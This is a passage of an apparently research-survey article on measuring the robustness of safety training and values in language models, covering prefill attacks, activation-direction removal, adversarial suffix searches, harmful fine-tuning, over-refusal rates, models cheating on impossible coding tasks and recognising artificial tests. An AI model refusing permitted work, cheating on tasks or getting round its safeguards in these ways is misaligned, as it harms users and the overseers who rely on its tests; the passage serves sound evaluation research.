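Every model scored below chance. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Results varied more by value, with rates of 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism. When the models reasoned before answering, the overall rate fell from 30% to 25%, apparently because their explanations often focused on the surface features.

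A low score isn't clearly a mistake, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly and a preference for frequent updates is easier to spot than a preference for avoiding harm. But the models scored only 33% when told which explanation to use, so they also had trouble working out what the value was. When Ashkinaze and colleagues stated the user's value, models predicted the choice correctly 95% of the time and people 91%. The study didn't test people on the main task, so nobody knows whether they would score above 30%.

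The benchmark needs only replies, but it measures what models infer from examples in a prompt. The same design could test what training puts into a model. Researchers could train a base model on harmful requests that are all informal, which it should refuse, and harmless ones that are all formal, which it should answer. They would then swap the styles and compute

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful, formal}) + P(\text{answer} \mid \text{harmless, informal})\big]$$

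A model that had learned to avoid harm would score 1, and one that had learned to refuse informal requests would score 0. A model that refused everything would score 0.5. Outsiders testing a finished commercial model would have to guess which surface features were correlated with harm in its training data, so a high score might mean only that they had guessed wrong.

A broader test is to train a model in one field and examine it in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with health conversations and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them. The model then did better than a comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In a separate check with conversations from many fields, rewarding general helpfulness on those same conversations produced no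 significant improvement, so the gains came from what the training rewarded and not from the conversations alone.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) went further and trained models on abstract positive traits without mentioning harms. It reports that these models resisted attacks about as well as models trained with an established method that uses over 150,000 examples, roughly a thousand times as many. Training like this can't teach a model what harmful requests look like, but it might strengthen a disposition the model already had.

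People's names for values may be a poor guide to what a model has learned. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained copies of four base models, each on one of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and tested the copies on 66 values. The similarity of two values' descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a much better predictor (0.45). A test that groups cases by what people would call the same principle may therefore group them differently from the model.

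### Trained character under pressure

The five measures can also test broader traits than refusal. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 different characters, including a poetic one, a loving one and a malicious one. They reasoned that a model only playing a character should drop it when told to stop acting. To test this, they added one of eight such instructions to 500 ordinary prompts and had a trained classifier guess the character from each reply. Characters that came from a system prompt often vanished, while those from fine-tuning were the most robust on average.

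In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual neutral voice, and the character-trained model wrote the next one when the user asked for more. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means every character was identified correctly. "Full training" adds a stage that trains the model on its own writing about its character.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
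|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model in character | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Maiya and colleagues call this depth of character, and it is good evidence of robustness to one kind of input change. However, a classifier can recognise a poetic assistant from its metaphors alone. The researchers say their training changes the manner of replies more than the content, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model would make different choices.

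Liu and colleagues tested choices more directly by training 64 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on six values, and then inserting an earlier reply that went against those values. They counted how often a model that had originally acted on its values still did so afterwards, so that a model wouldn't score badly just because it had learned the values poorly. Copies whose six values had similar internal representations resisted better, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation is moderate, but it suggests that values that fit together are harder to dislodge.

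Robustness also differs from trait to trait. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) trained undesirable traits out of Llama-3.1-8B, then had another model reword each question five times in response to Llama's answers. On a 100-point scale of how well each trait stayed suppressed, flattery fell from 99.5 to 75.5 and making things up fell from 90.5 to 70.5. Impoliteness stayed at 100, so testing for it alone would have made the training look more robust than it was.

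### A combined measure

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, combine several kinds of depth by finding the weakest intervention that shifts a value. They measure values through survey questions on ten dimensions, such as power, tradition and security. A value is at level 1 if a prompt can shift it enough, level 2 if shifting it takes step-by-step reasoning, level 3 if it takes fine-tuning, and level 4 if even fine-tuning doesn't shift it enough.

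Values within the same model can differ in depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, six of the ten values were at level 1, two at level 2 and two at level 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven were at level 1, two at level 3 and one, tradition, at level 4.

The scale combines robustness to prompts and persistence under training into one ranking, which assumes that whatever resists prompts takes more effort to change. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model shows that a model can have one without the other. The levels are also hard to reproduce from the published shifts. A prompt moved the value of stimulation by the same amount in both models, and fine-tuning moved it further in Llama, yet the value is at level 1 in Llama and level 3 in Qwen. And a model's survey answers may not match its behavior.

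### An invented example

Models X and Y and all their numbers are invented. Developers trained both models to refuse the same informally worded harmful requests, and each now refuses 98% of plain harmful requests in that style.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless continuation after 50 forced tokens (base model: 5%) | 8% | 85% |
| Candidate strings tried before half the requests flip | 200,000 | 3,000 |
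| Directions removed before refusal stops | 1 | 14 |
| Harmful examples needed to halve refusal | 4,000 | 60 |
| Principle score $V$ | 0.93 | 0.20 |

Model X has learned to refuse harmful requests whatever their style, and finding an input that makes it comply takes a long search. But once a harmful answer has begun, its training does almost nothing to stop it. A company that runs X on its own computers and forbids prefills, in which the user writes the first words of the reply, could reasonably rely on its refusals. If a developer released the weights, anyone could use a prefill or remove one direction from X's activations, and the training on 4,000 examples would not prevent harmful answers.

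Model Y nearly always abandons a harmful answer, so it resists prefills. But it would be wrong to say that it has learned to avoid harm, because it mostly refuses informal requests and answers formal ones. Although its refusals don't depend on any one part of the network, 60 examples are enough to halve them. Averaging the five results would hide these differences, and calling either model's values simply "deep" or "shallow" would be misleading.

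### High scores for the wrong reasons

Most of these measures detect change or stability, neither of which is necessarily good, so someone still has to judge whether the behaviour is worth keeping. A model trained to give harmful advice at every point in its reply would have a high KL divergence from the base model throughout the reply. Maiya and colleagues included their malicious character in the same averages as the loving one, so a malicious character can also be deep by their measure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes a model's survey answers more consistent without necessarily bringing them closer to people's answers.

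A model that ignores every prompt will look very robust, but testers can catch this by including changes that the model ought to follow. Jagadeesh and colleagues added instructions to play a careless medical adviser before health questions. Their specially trained model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.34, while a comparison model's fell from 0.40 to 0.14. With instructions to be a careful adviser, both models improved by about 0.09. The trained model was therefore harder to steer towards harm than the comparison model, but just as easy to steer towards good advice.

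A model that refuses everything would also do well on the recovery curve, the search for suffixes and perhaps persistence. For this reason, researchers should run each of these measures on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones and report the difference:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless lookalike})$$

A model that refuses everything scores 0. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* follows part of this advice by reporting needless refusals alongside its attack results. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trained model refused 23.9% of the questions in their alignment tests, up from 13.2% for the comparison model, so they instead looked only at questions that both models had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

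Developers can also train a model to do well on the measure itself. Young's recovery penalty, for instance, directly raises the probabilities that Young uses to define recoverability. The remedy is to test the model with openings, attacks and types of cases that were kept out of training, and to make them realistic, since a model may recognise an artificial test. Of the 53 tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues used, 16 drew on real conversations with users. Their model improved on 14 of these, by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points over all 53. The gain might be smaller because part of the improvement is limited to artificial tests, or just because these 16 tests measure different things.

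Finally, refusal is a poor measure of honesty or care. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on different alignment tests were only weakly related across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, with an average rank correlation of 0.11. Researchers studying honesty would need to apply the five measures to it directly, for example by forcing a reply to open with a false claim and seeing whether the model corrects it.

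### What works on closed models

Testers who can only send messages to a model can try new cases, reword requests, change the system prompt where the company allows it, and run searches that use only the model's replies. These methods can measure much of input margin and principle. The recovery curve requires prefilling. If a company blocks prefilling but accepts conversations with rewritten earlier replies, testers can use designs like those of Maiya and colleagues or Liu and colleagues instead. They can measure persistence only if the company lets customers fine-tune the model. The KL profile and internal spread require the weights, so only the developer and those it gives access to can measure them.

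Outsiders also usually test a whole product, which may include filters that block harmful output. Cartagena and Teixeira avoided this problem in their own test system by recording the forbidden tool calls a model attempted before any safeguard could block them. With the safeguards on, all six models leaked less private data but attempted forbidden calls just as often. A tester who counted only leaks would have attributed the improvement to the models instead of the safeguards.
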